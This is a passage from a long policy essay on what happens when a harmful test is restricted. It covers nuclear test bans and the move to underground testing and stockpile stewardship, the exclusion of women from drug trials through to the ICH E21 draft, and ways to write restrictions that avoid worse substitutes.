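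The United States began moving its tests underground before the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, so the treaty did not cause the whole shift. All ten American tests in 1961 were underground, as were 57 of the 96 in 1962. The Soviet record is stronger evidence that the treaty had an effect, because 78 of the 79 Soviet tests in 1962 were above ground and none were after the treaty. France and China refused to sign and together conducted another 69 tests above ground, the last in 1980. They are only a rough comparison group, since a country that wanted to test above ground had a reason not to sign. France also moved its tests underground after 1974 without joining the treaty, so other pressures must have mattered too.

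President Kennedy's efforts to get the treaty ratified also suggest that it encouraged underground testing. He promised a vigorous underground programme to win over the military and the Senate. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, judges that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

### Less fallout, and what still escaped

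An explosion above ground releases all its radioactive debris. One of the most dangerous products is strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years. It behaves like calcium, so it passes through grass and milk into people's bones. In the American diet, it rose from 4–8 picocuries per gram of calcium in 1961 to 8–13 in 1962. The tests also produced carbon-14, nearly doubling its natural level in the air of the northern hemisphere by the mid-1960s.

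*Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked at about 0.14 millisieverts in 1963 and fell almost tenfold by 1979. Natural sources give people about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so the peak added little to any one person's dose, but fallout reached the whole world's population. The decline took years because debris high in the atmosphere comes down slowly and French and Chinese tests kept adding more.

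Underground tests did less harm partly because rock trapped the debris and partly because the explosions were smaller. UNSCEAR counts 543 atmospheric tests totaling 440 megatons and 1,876 underground tests totaling 90 megatons. It counts devices exploded together as separate tests, so its underground total is higher than SIPRI's. The average yield was therefore about 810 kilotons in the atmosphere and 48 kilotons underground.

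Some debris still escaped from underground tests, a process engineers call venting. UNSCEAR cites 32 underground tests in Nevada, about 4% of those conducted there, that contaminated land outside the test site. In December 1970 the Baneberry test, with a yield of about 10 kilotons, broke through to the surface and contaminated 86 workers. The government then suspended testing for about six months. Nobody has published a complete list of tests that vented worldwide. Even a well-contained test leaves radioactive material in the rock, where groundwater may reach it.

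The treaty restricts venting by forbidding underground explosions that spread debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them. This gave governments a reason to contain their tests, but it did not protect people living near the site.

For weapon designers, underground tests were a good substitute for atmospheric ones, but they were cruder for measuring some effects. In the Diamond Sculls test of 1972, radiation travelled 2,000 feet along a pipe in a tunnel to chambers that held the experiments, and doors closed behind it before the debris arrived. Such a test can show whether radiation damages a component, but it cannot reproduce how a burst high above the earth disrupts radio and electrical systems over a wide area, as American tests over the Pacific did in 1962.

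Whether the switch was an improvement depends on how one values the findings. A supporter of nuclear deterrence could accept the formula in the opening section, which counts findings as a benefit. But someone who thought better warheads made the world more dangerous would count many of the findings as harm, and would conclude that the treaty reduced fallout without addressing the larger danger.

### Inspections, earthquakes and the 150-kiloton limit

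American, Soviet and British negotiators had tried since 1958 to ban all tests. Their governments could check a ban on atmospheric tests from outside a country's borders, because aircraft can collect the drifting debris. But a well-contained underground test sends out little except seismic waves, which can resemble those of a small earthquake.

The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government saw inspections as a cover for spying. By early 1963 it was offering two or three a year, while the United States had lowered its demand to seven. The two governments never agreed on a number, so they banned only the tests they could monitor from a distance.

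American physicists had also worked out how to hide a test. If a device explodes in a large underground cavity, the gas has room to expand and pushes less sharply on the rock. Seismologists call this decoupling. In 1966 the United States tried it in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than that of an ordinary buried explosion of the same size.

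Governments still worry about this method. On 30 September 2026, the American nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to American allegations that China uses this method to test in secret.

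In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They began to observe the limit on 31 March 1976. The U.S. Department of Energy notes a series of high-yield American tests that month, another rush before a deadline. The limit changed the size of tests much more than their number. Together, the two countries conducted 182 tests from 1971 to 1974 and 178 from 1977 to 1980.

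Enforcing the limit caused a new dispute, because analysts estimated yields from seismic waves, and the same explosion sends a stronger signal through some kinds of rock than others. The treaty stalled in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, which the Soviet government would hardly have considered in 1963. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

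### From explosions to stockpile stewardship

The United States conducted its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992 and began a moratorium in October. President Clinton extended it and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. France and China tested almost until the end of the negotiations. According to Hall (2026) in *30 years later*, both announced during the talks that they needed more tests first. From the start of 1995, France conducted six tests and China four.

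Instead of leaving the weapons laboratories to find their own substitute, the American government funded one, called stockpile stewardship. Its aim is to keep existing weapons safe and reliable without exploding them. It divides the old test into parts:

| Method | What scientists do | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | Calculate the explosion and compare the model with data from past tests | Faults that the model leaves out |
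| Implosion with a stand-in metal | Squeeze a mock pit with explosives and take X-ray images | How real plutonium behaves |
| Subcritical experiment | Shock real plutonium with explosives, without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction | The nuclear explosion itself |
| Laser experiment | Compress a tiny capsule of fusion fuel with 192 laser beams | Whether a full-size weapon works |
| Dismantling | Take sample weapons apart and look for cracks, corrosion and other ageing | How much a defect would reduce the yield |

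Simulations connect these results. If engineers find a crack in a component, they can measure it, add it to the model and calculate whether the weapon would still reach its intended yield. The model's credibility depends on data from past nuclear tests, much as non-animal assessments of cosmetics depend on old animal studies.

The programme is expensive. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing Index* (2012) puts the government's budget request for weapons activities at $5.3 billion for 1999 and $7.6 billion for 2013, both in 2010 dollars, an increase of 43%. By 2024 Congress was providing about $19 billion, unadjusted for inflation. These sums overstate the cost of the substitute for testing because they also cover factories, repairs and other work that the country would need even if it still tested.

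### Evidence that stewardship works

Since the mid-1990s, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces have assessed the stockpile every year and stated whether any problem requires an explosive test. None of their public conclusions has called for one. The directors know the weapons better than any outsider, but they also run the programme they are judging, and outsiders cannot see most of the data. Their interests are mixed, though, because a return to testing would also bring the laboratories money.

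The study of ageing plutonium is more open to outside review. As plutonium decays, it knocks its atoms out of place and leaves helium behind. Scientists feared that after some decades this might change how a weapon's plutonium core, or pit, behaves when explosives compress it. To study these effects before any plutonium was old enough to show them, the laboratories added a faster-decaying form of the metal to samples, which made them age many times faster than normal.

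In 2006 JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the American government, reviewed the results. It concluded that pits in most weapon types would last more than 100 years, about twice as long as earlier estimates, and that the laboratories had ways to deal with the rest. In 2019 JASON found no sign of an imminent problem but urged more research on ageing and a prompt return to making new pits. Accelerated ageing is itself a proxy test, and it may not reproduce every slow change in a real pit.

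Stewardship is therefore a fairly good way to check whether a tested design still works, but a much cruder way to find out whether a radically new design would work. Supporters of the 1996 treaty see this limit as one of the treaty's purposes, because a state that cannot test new designs will find it harder to improve its arsenal.

### The argument for explosions

Some critics doubt that simulation can replace explosive tests even for existing weapons. A simulated warhead, like a simulated network in a cyber evaluation, can fail only in ways that its model includes. Engineers also replace old parts with ones made from new materials or by new methods, so weapons differ a little more from the tested designs with each refurbishment. Almost all the designers who saw their own weapons tested have retired.

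The critics can also point out that in 1987, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory told Congress that a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed explosive tests after deployment to resolve problems. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, replied that most of the problems came from designs that had been tested too little before deployment, many of them around the time of the 1958 moratorium. If he was right, the record shows the danger of deploying poorly tested designs, and is weaker evidence that well-tested ones develop problems as they age.

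Explosive tests were never frequent enough to measure reliability statistically. If ten weapons of one type all explode as intended, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the arithmetic used earlier for image-model add-ons. But a design fault would affect every weapon of that type, so a single test might reveal it.

Another argument concerns fairness between rivals. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators in March 2026 that Russia and China had conducted underground nuclear explosions and that not testing put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Both countries deny the charge, and some experts dispute it.

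Even if the allegation is true, the United States would not necessarily gain by testing. Specialists cited in Losey's *Experts* (2025) think other countries would respond with their own tests and use them to catch up. The United States can draw on the results of more than 1,000 tests for its simulations, while the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 45 tests for China. Simulation is therefore most valuable to the country that tested most before the restriction, and a new round of testing would reduce that country's lead.

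### American policy since October 2025

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of missiles and other delivery systems. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later clarified that the plan did not involve underground nuclear explosions, according to Mail.ru's *В ООН предрекли опасную «спираль» при возобновлении ядерных испытаний*.

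Other officials have left the possibility open. In February 2026 Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw repeated that the United States would return to testing on an equal basis but ruled out huge atmospheric explosions, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026). In March DiNanno did not rule out underground explosions but told the Senate that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like.

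The American case rests partly on an alleged Chinese test on 22 June 2020. The organisation that runs the 1996 treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more and that these events were far smaller, so the data alone cannot establish their cause (РИА Новости, *В ОДВЗЯИ не подтвердили, что Китай испытывал ядерное оружие в 2020 году*, 2026). Testing could therefore move out of sight, to explosions below that size.

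The 1996 treaty has still not entered into force because it lacks nine required ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, counts fewer than a dozen nuclear explosions since 1996, after more than 2,000 before. Altun and Oran (2026), in *Türkiye, nükleer deneme karşıtı anlaşmanın güçlü destekçilerinden biri*, report that Floyd warned in April that the risk of renewed testing was at its highest in recent years.

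As of late October 2026, neither the American government nor major news outlets had reported any American nuclear explosion after 1992. NNSA describes the September blast in Nevada as a non-nuclear chemical explosion. The last confirmed nuclear test by any country was North Korea's in September 2017.

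## Drug trials that excluded women who were or might become pregnant

In 1977, the US government advised drug companies to exclude most women of childbearing age from early trials. It planned no substitute for that testing, though it funded one when it stopped nuclear test explosions. Women in the excluded group still fell ill, and doctors treated them with drugs whose first trials had left them out. Each prescription in effect tested the drug, but with no comparison group and usually nobody assigned to record the result.

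### Two drugs that harmed children

Thalidomide was a sedative that many women took for nausea in early pregnancy. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Women's Participation in Clinical Studies* (1994), the drug reached the market in 1958, and 20 countries allowed its sale without a prescription. By 1962 about 8,000 children had been born with severe malformations, mostly of the limbs. The United States had not approved the drug, but the manufacturer supplied it to "investigating" doctors, who gave it to many American women.

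Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic hormone that doctors widely prescribed in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent miscarriage. Large controlled trials found that it did not work, but enthusiastic doctors relied on smaller, more favourable studies. About 20 years later, some of the daughters of women who had taken it developed a rare vaginal cancer. The expensive lawsuits that followed encouraged companies to exclude women who might become pregnant from drug trials, even before the government advised it.

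### Whom the guideline covered

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug may go on sale in the United States. Companies normally test a new drug for safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers (phase 1), then look for signs that it works in patients (phase 2), and finally run large trials (phase 3). They also study its effects on reproduction in animals, in separate tests for fertility, for birth defects, and for harm around birth and afterwards. The Institute of Medicine's *Legal Considerations* (1994) explains how the 1977 guideline tied women's participation to those animal studies:

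| Stage | When women able to become pregnant could take part |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 and early phase 2 | Not at all |
| Later phase 2 | After adequate evidence of efficacy and relative safety, and animal tests for birth defects and female fertility |
| Phase 3 | After all the animal reproduction studies |

The FDA applied its guideline to any "premenopausal female capable of becoming pregnant", including women who used contraception, single women and women whose husbands had had a vasectomy. Merton (1994), in *Impact of Current Federal Regulations on the Inclusion of Female Subjects*, writes that this definition amounted to "all fertile women". She also points out that companies did not have to do the animal studies at any particular time, and that the guideline did not specify how a bad result should affect women's participation.

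A woman could take an experimental drug before the animal studies were complete if it might save or prolong her life. She could also take one if animal tests had already shown that drugs of its class could cause birth defects, presumably because another animal study would add little. The last exception was for women who had lived in an institution long enough for doctors to be sure they were not pregnant.

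The guideline was not legally binding, but companies had good reason to follow it, because research that followed it qualified for consideration when they applied for approval. Men faced no comparable restriction. A company could sometimes give them a drug that had damaged reproduction in male animals, as long as it warned them and advised them not to father a child during the trial.

Separate federal rules from 1975 covered research on pregnant women. They applied to studies funded by the health department, though many ethics boards used them more widely. The research could begin only after appropriate studies in animals and in people who were not pregnant, and it had to either serve the mother's health or pose minimal risk to the fetus.

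### The reversal in 1993

In the 1980s AIDS activists campaigned for earlier access to experimental drugs, and women's health advocates attacked the exclusion as paternalistic. The FDA reversed its advice on 22 July 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA to Change Drug Research Policy on Women* (1993), the commissioner, David Kessler, argued that reliable contraception had made the near-absolute restriction unnecessary.

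The new guideline encourages most women who could become pregnant to join early trials, even before all the animal reproduction studies are complete. FDA's *Evaluation of Sex Differences in Clinical Investigations* (2025) lists the precautions that replaced exclusion. Investigators should test participants for pregnancy, counsel them about contraception or abstinence, and tell them what remains unknown about the risk to a fetus. Companies should also analyse results by sex.

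Many companies continued to exclude women. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don’t Include Women* describes a review of some 4,000 trials from the previous three years, in which about a quarter still excluded women of childbearing age solely because they might become pregnant. In 2000 FDA gave itself the power to halt trials for life-threatening diseases if they excluded men or women only because of a possible risk to reproduction (BioCentury, *New FDA rule on clinical trial subjects*, 2000). A draft announced in the Federal Register in January 2025 would replace the 1993 guideline with new advice on enrolling women and analysing results by sex.

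If a quarter of trials kept the exclusion after FDA had dropped it, the guideline was not the only cause. Merton argues that the federal rules themselves came from a research tradition that excluded women for other reasons. One reason was fear of lawsuits. FDA's *Executive Summary--Gender Studies in Product Development* summarises a talk by Janice Bush of the Janssen Research Foundation, a drug company's research arm. She knew of few substantial claims by trial participants, but in many states a child harmed by a parent's medical decision can sue on reaching adulthood. Bush also said that companies had enrolled more women, and enrolled them earlier, since 1993. This suggests that the guideline had made some difference, but she gave no figures.

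### What the withdrawn drugs show

How far women were missing from trials is disputed. According to FDA's *Charge to the Workshop*, Kessler said that women's share of participants generally reflected how common the condition was, but that companies did not routinely analyse the results by sex. *Women's Health*, a 2001 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also found women sufficiently represented in new drug testing overall. But they made up only 22% of participants in the first small safety trials, so men in effect stood in for women when companies were learning how the body handles a drug and which doses people tolerate.

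An earlier report from the same year, GAO's *Drug Safety* (2001), is often cited as evidence that this did harm. GAO looked at the ten prescription drugs withdrawn from the American market from 1997 to 2000 and found that eight had posed greater health risks for women. For four of the eight, the reason may simply be that more women took them. One of these, Lotronex, had approval only for women. Doctors had prescribed the other four widely to both sexes:

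| Drug | Used for | Approved | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldane | Allergies | May 1985 | Irregular heartbeat, sometimes fatal |
| Hismanal | Allergies | December 1988 | The same |
| Propulsid | Digestive disorders | 29 July 1993 | The same |
| Posicor | High blood pressure and angina | June 1997 | Slowed heart rate and drug interactions |

The approval dates fit the suspicion that the guideline played a part. The FDA approved Seldane and Hismanal while the guideline was in force and Propulsid one week after its reversal. The link is also biologically plausible, because these three drugs can lengthen the interval between the heart's contractions. That interval is naturally longer in women, and male hormones make the heart less sensitive to the drugs' effect. Early trials that measured heart rhythm in women might have revealed this difference.

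But the fatal arrhythmia is rare, so trials with a few thousand patients could miss it regardless of who took part. With Seldane, the danger arose when patients also took medicines that its label warned against. GAO did not compare these drugs with others tested under different rules, and ten withdrawals are too few for firm conclusions. Its report shows that some dangers to women were discovered only after the drugs went on sale, but not that the guideline kept trials from finding them earlier.

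### Medicines taken in pregnancy

The use of drugs untested in the people taking them is much easier to document among pregnant women. Gerbier and Panchaud (2023), in *Specialty grand challenge editorial innovative approaches for pharmacoepidemiologic research in pregnancy*, cite surveys in which 50% to 81% of women reported taking at least one drug during pregnancy. Yet *Developmental Toxicity Studies* reports that 95% of the clinical trials under way in the United States in 2011 and 2012 excluded pregnant women, and only 1% were designed for them.

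Most human data on birth defects therefore come from exposures that nobody planned as research. *Regulatory Considerations for the Mother, Fetus and Neonate in Fetal Pharmacology Modeling* lists women who conceive during a trial, take a drug before they know they are pregnant, or need continuing treatment for an existing illness. There are usually too few of them for an adequate statistical analysis. It is also hard to identify the cause of a defect. About 3% of all babies have a major birth defect, so if a woman with epilepsy has an affected baby, the cause may be her drug, her illness or chance.

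Adam, Polifka and Friedman (2011), in *Evolving knowledge of the teratogenicity of medications in human pregnancy*, measured how slowly this method works. They used TERIS, a system for rating the risk that a drug causes birth defects. Of 172 drugs that FDA approved from 2000 to 2010, the risk was still undetermined for 168, and for 126 there were no data. Of 468 drugs approved between 1980 and 2000, only 23 had moved by a full risk category or more in the previous ten years. On average, a drug that started with an undetermined risk took 27 years to get a more precise rating.

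Most of the drugs whose risk in pregnancy is "undetermined" may be harmless. But while the risk is unknown, a woman may take a drug that damages her child, or stop taking one she needs because her doctor cannot tell her it is safe.

The 27-year and 95% figures describe the results of a wider practice, to which the 1975 rules, the fear of lawsuits and ordinary caution all contributed. They do not measure the effect of the 1977 guideline, because both concern pregnant women, whom the 1993 reversal did not bring into trials. Many of the drugs approved after 2000 also went through trials when the guideline was no longer in force. Women took untested medicines in pregnancy long before 1977, so exclusion from trials did not create this substitute for testing, but it meant that nothing better replaced it.

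### The COVID-19 vaccines

When Pfizer and Moderna began large trials of their COVID-19 vaccines in July 2020, no American rule barred pregnant women from taking part. The FDA had encouraged developers to think early about the data that would support including them. Both companies excluded them anyway, while animal reproduction studies were still unfinished. This example therefore concerns the practice of exclusion, which continued after the guideline ended.

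The FDA authorised both vaccines in December 2020, and American health authorities let pregnant women decide for themselves whether to be vaccinated. Health workers had priority, and many were women of childbearing age. By the end of February 2021, more than 35,000 vaccinated people had reported a pregnancy to v-safe, a smartphone-based monitoring system run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

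This time there were systematic records but no randomised comparison group, and the first results were easy to misread. Among the first 827 women in the CDC's registry whose pregnancies had ended, 104 had miscarried. That rate of 12.6% looked normal, but it was misleading because 700 of the 827 had received their first dose in the last third of pregnancy, when a loss no longer counts as a miscarriage. Opponents of the vaccines divided the 104 by the other 127 women and announced a miscarriage rate of 82%. Their figure was even more misleading, because most women vaccinated early in pregnancy were still pregnant and so were not counted.

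The CDC later followed about 2,500 women vaccinated before 20 weeks of pregnancy or shortly before conception. Their estimated risk of miscarriage was about 14%, or 13% after adjusting for age, which is within the usual range. A separate study of about 105,000 American pregnancies found that women who miscarried were no more likely to have been vaccinated recently than women whose pregnancies continued. Observational studies answered the main safety question fairly well, but only after many women had already had to decide whether to be vaccinated.

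Pfizer started a randomised trial of its Covid-19 vaccine in pregnant women in February 2021. It planned to enrol about 4,000 women but enrolled roughly 350. As health authorities began to recommend vaccination in pregnancy, few women wanted to risk getting a placebo, and giving them one became hard to justify. Once many pregnant women are using an untested product, a trial can become impossible to run.

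Waiting was also risky, because among American women with symptoms of COVID-19, those who were pregnant were about three times as likely to need intensive care and 1.7 times as likely to die. The CDC did not firmly recommend vaccination in pregnancy until August 2021. In Scotland, 32% of women who gave birth that October had received two doses, compared with 77% of all women aged 18 to 44. Of the infected pregnant women admitted to critical care in Scotland since vaccination began, 98% were unvaccinated. That share overstates the vaccine's protection, because few pregnant women had been vaccinated for much of the period.

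Exclusion from the trials was only one cause of the low uptake. British authorities advised against routine vaccination in pregnancy until April 2021, partly because they lacked trial data, and false claims about fertility spread widely. Bilinski, Emanuel and Ciaranello (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the missing trial with a model, and estimated that a trial showing the vaccine was safe in pregnancy could have prevented about 8% of American maternal deaths from COVID-19 between March and November 2021, and about 1% of stillbirths. The estimate depends on how many more women would have accepted the vaccine after such a trial, which nobody could observe.

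Even in a prompt trial, a woman vaccinated in the first weeks of pregnancy in August 2020 would have given birth around April 2021, so full results on birth defects could have come only a few months before the CDC's recommendation. Results for women vaccinated late in pregnancy could have come much sooner.

### The case for exclusion

Unlike an adult volunteer, a fetus cannot accept the risk of a trial or withdraw from it, and a malformed limb is permanent. Thalidomide damaged fetuses during a period of about two weeks early in pregnancy, when many women do not yet know that they are pregnant. Contraception sometimes fails, so some fetuses will be exposed if trials admit women who could become pregnant.

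The benefits also differ between a trial and ordinary care. A pregnant patient who takes an established epilepsy drug is treated for a serious illness, while a healthy volunteer in a phase 1 trial gets no medical benefit. FDA gave this lack of benefit as a reason for the 1977 policy. Animal studies cannot remove the danger either. Thalidomide did not cause birth defects in rats and mice, so a company could have tested it on both and missed the risk.

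Critics of exclusion reply that the thalidomide disaster resulted from a failure to test the drug before sale. The Institute of Medicine's history makes this point about both drugs, since neither disaster resulted from women's participation in formal research. The American "investigating" doctors complicate the argument because they were nominally running trials, though their work was closer to handing out an unapproved drug than to conducting a controlled study.

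A rough calculation shows how much a proper trial could have achieved. Suppose that thalidomide harmed one in five children exposed in the critical weeks, which is at the low end of the estimates. If 20 women had taken it then, the chance of at least two affected children would have been

$$1-0.8^{20}-20(0.2)(0.8)^{19}\approx 0.93.$$

These limb defects are so rare that two cases in such a small group would have alerted researchers. The trial would have injured about four children, whereas selling the drug injured about 8,000. This difference supports the critics, but few people would want to run a trial that injured about four children.

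The case for trials in pregnancy is weaker for less obvious harms. A trial would need about 5,300 women in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in major birth defects from 3% to 4%, and few companies would run one that large. No trial of ordinary length could have found the cancers that DES caused, and the trials that showed the drug didn't work had too little influence on doctors.

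The argument for exclusion is strongest in the first trials of a drug, when the animal studies are incomplete and the volunteers have nothing to gain. It is much weaker for a drug that pregnant women will certainly take once it is on sale. Keeping them out of every trial protects a few dozen or a few hundred fetuses from exposure under supervision, but thousands are then exposed without supervision after the drug is sold.

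### Current practice and ICH E21

Some older barriers to enrolling pregnant women are gone. Since 2019, US rules on human research have no longer listed pregnant women among the groups vulnerable to coercion, a change Merton had recommended 25 years earlier. The separate conditions for federally funded research on pregnant women still apply.

The FDA now often requires or recommends a pregnancy registry when it approves a drug. A registry enrols women who have taken the drug and follows their pregnancies, which supplies some of the records that ordinary care lacks. *The 50-year Quest for Better Pregnancy Data* says registries organised by disease have made it possible to compare the risks of different epilepsy drugs, and of different HIV drugs. It also warns that they are hard to complete on time, and that recent reviews still find too little information for more than 80% of drugs on the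 market.

The main attempt to change the trials themselves is E21, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The ICH set up an expert group in June 2023 and endorsed a draft, *Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials* (2025), on 14 May 2025. Under the draft, companies would plan for pregnant and breastfeeding participants early in a drug's development and complete the necessary animal studies in time to admit them. The draft also describes when a woman who becomes pregnant during a trial may stay in it. It keeps the order of testing that defenders of exclusion care about, but exclusion would no longer be the normal outcome.

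The European regulator's consultation ran from June to September 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E21 Guideline on inclusion of pregnant and breastfeeding individuals* (2025). The regulator has since published the comments, which the expert group still has to work through. The final guideline is not expected until early 2028, according to *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*. Like the 1977 guideline, it will be a recommendation, so its effect will depend on how firmly regulators ask companies to justify leaving pregnant women out.

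## How to write a restriction that does not produce a worse substitute

The ICH draft is meant to correct a practice of exclusion that American regulators helped establish in the 1970s. Legislators can avoid the need for some corrections like this by asking, before they restrict a test, what testers will do instead. Nobody has compared the same restriction written in two ways, so the case for any particular design rests on single examples and reasoning about incentives.

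### Comparing substitutes before the ban

Chemicals regulators already compare replacements using a procedure called alternatives assessment. The US National Research Council's *A Framework to Guide Selection of Chemical Alternatives* (2014) combines elements of ten earlier frameworks and tools into 13 steps. The right-hand column of the table adapts these steps to testing methods.

| Step | For a chemical | For a testing method |
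|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the chemical of concern | Identify the test and the harm it does |
| 2 | Consult the people affected, set goals, and define what the chemical does in the product | Define the question that the test answers |
| 3 | List possible replacements, including changes of material or design | List what testers might do instead, including nothing |
| 4 | Check whether any replacement is available | The same |
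| 5 | Gather physical and chemical properties | Record the access, equipment and skill each method needs |
| 6 | Compare hazards to people and wildlife, and likely exposure | Compare the harm per test and the likely number of tests |
| 7 | Pick out the safer replacements | The same |
| 8 | Look for harm elsewhere, from manufacture to disposal | Look for harm to outsiders, such as animals that supply a reagent |
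| 9 | If useful, study performance, cost and life cycle in more detail | Measure how well each method answers the question |
| 10–11 | Decide which replacements are acceptable and, if necessary, rank them | The same |
| 12 | Make the switch and watch for unintended effects | Track what testers do |
| 13 | Where nothing acceptable exists, design something new | Develop a new method |

Steps 4, 7 and 10 can each lead to step 13. If no replacement passes, the assessors give researchers a record of how each one failed.

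The outcome depends heavily on the definitions in step 2. The council gives the example of a flame retardant, pentabromodiphenyl ether. If assessors define only that chemical as the problem, its close relative decabromodiphenyl ether counts as a possible replacement, but defining the whole family as the problem rules it out. The Stockholm Convention added decabromodiphenyl ether to its list of banned pollutants in 2017. Assessors may also find in step 2 that a chemical serves no necessary function, in which case the manufacturer can leave it out.

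The framework needs one change to suit safety tests, which is to make the study of performance mandatory. That study is optional now because a regulator can leave a manufacturer to find out whether a new flame retardant works. But a safety test exists only to provide information, so a comparison that omits performance would miss the main way a substitute can be cruder.

An assessment can also fail by comparing the wrong substitutes. A careful official listing lawful alternatives to questions about criminal records would have thought of references and work history, but might not have foreseen that employers would guess from applicants' names who had a record. Assessments also take time, during which the old harm continues, and the council warns that small firms may lack the expertise to carry one out.

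In *Risk versus Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) offer a simpler check that helps with step 8. They distinguish the target risk, which a rule is meant to reduce, from any countervailing risk, which the rule creates or increases. They ask whether the countervailing risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

| Countervailing risk | Same people | Different people |
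|---|---|---|
| Same type of harm | Risk offset: cashiers handle BPS instead of BPA | Risk transfer: jobs lost by Black applicants after credit-check bans |
| Different type of harm | Risk substitution: patients undergo surgery instead of a scan | Risk transformation: fewer intrusions during cyber tests, but more undetected faults in released models |

Legislators easily overlook the new risks in the right-hand column, because the people who bear them have no part in the original dispute. Graham and Wiener also look for "risk-superior" options, which reduce both risks at once, such as a gentler test that is just as informative.

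Critics reply that this kind of analysis favours inaction. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, argue that analysts look for the unintended harms of a rule but neglect its unintended benefits. For example, if the animal-testing deadlines hastened the irritation tests that other industries now use, an analyst who counted only lost safety data would have judged the deadlines too harshly.

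### Banning a harm or a whole class of methods

Banning one method by name encourages testers to switch to the most similar method that is still legal. When Massachusetts banned honesty tests by name, publishers rewrote their questions to ask about dependability. Legislators can prevent this by banning the harm itself or every method that shares the harmful feature.

The largest current attempt at a group restriction is the European Union's proposal on PFAS, synthetic chemicals whose strong carbon–fluorine bonds make them useful in waterproof and non-stick products but very slow to break down. According to the law firm CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* (2026), the proposal covers around 14,000 chemicals. A manufacturer could therefore replace one PFAS with another only if the rule exempted that use.

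Such a broad ban also covers uses that nobody can yet replace, so the proposal contains derogations, which are exemptions for particular uses, some with time limits. The trade publication SpecialChem's *ECHA supports EU-wide restriction on PFAS* (2026) explains that certain uses could continue where an immediate ban would do more harm than good. Deciding which uses qualify has taken years:

| Date | Stage |
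|---|---|
| January 2023 | ECHA receives the proposal |
| 2 March 2026 | ECHA's risk committee adopts its final opinion |
| 26 March 2026 | ECHA publishes the draft opinion of its socio-economic committee |
| 25 May 2026 | Consultation on the draft closes |
| End of 2026 | The socio-economic committee plans to finish its opinion |
| Later | The European Commission proposes a restriction under REACH |

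In June, ECHA (2026) said it still expected the final opinion by the end of the year. The ban is not yet law, because it still requires an amendment to the annex that lists REACH restrictions, which is the last step according to White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026).

Lawyers describe the exemptions differently. Covington's *ECHA Launches a New Public Consultation on a Proposed Universal Ban* (2026) reports that the committees recommend removing or sharply reducing many of the exemptions in the initial proposal. National Law Review's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (2026) finds them unchanged, but it compares the draft with an amended proposal from August 2025. ECHA's committees did not evaluate eight other sectors in detail, including military and some medical uses, so manufacturers in those sectors still do not know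 what they will have to replace, or when.

Breadth can also make a rule unclear. Minnesota's supreme court upheld the state's ban on any test "purporting to test" honesty only by reading it to cover only tests that claim to measure physiological changes. A rule on testing is usually clearer if it forbids the harm instead of describing the forbidden methods. For example, a rule against entering other people's computers without permission covers methods not yet invented but still allows sealed tests.

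### Permits, end dates and money

A legislator can preserve some of the information a dangerous test provides by permitting a few testers to continue, as the UK's testing defence for image models is meant to do. A small number of tests may be enough if the testers use them to learn which safer methods give the same results. A total ban prevents this comparison, so people have to rely on substitutes that nobody can check.

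Permit schemes often fail because of delay. Researchers can't use a legal permission if there is no application form, and officials who fear blame for an accident have little reason to approve anything. A permit scheme therefore needs published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. It must also specify what testers may keep and whom they must tell. A safe harbour suits less dangerous tests better, because researchers do not have to wait for approval.

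Another way to preserve information is to withdraw the old method only when a validated alternative is ready, as the OECD did with the lethal-dose test. But people who profit from the old method can then delay its replacement indefinitely by finding fault with each candidate. The EU postponed its cosmetics deadline twice while it waited for alternatives. A final date prevents endless postponement if legislators hold to it. An independent body should also judge the alternatives against a standard set in advance rather than against perfection, which the old method may not meet either.

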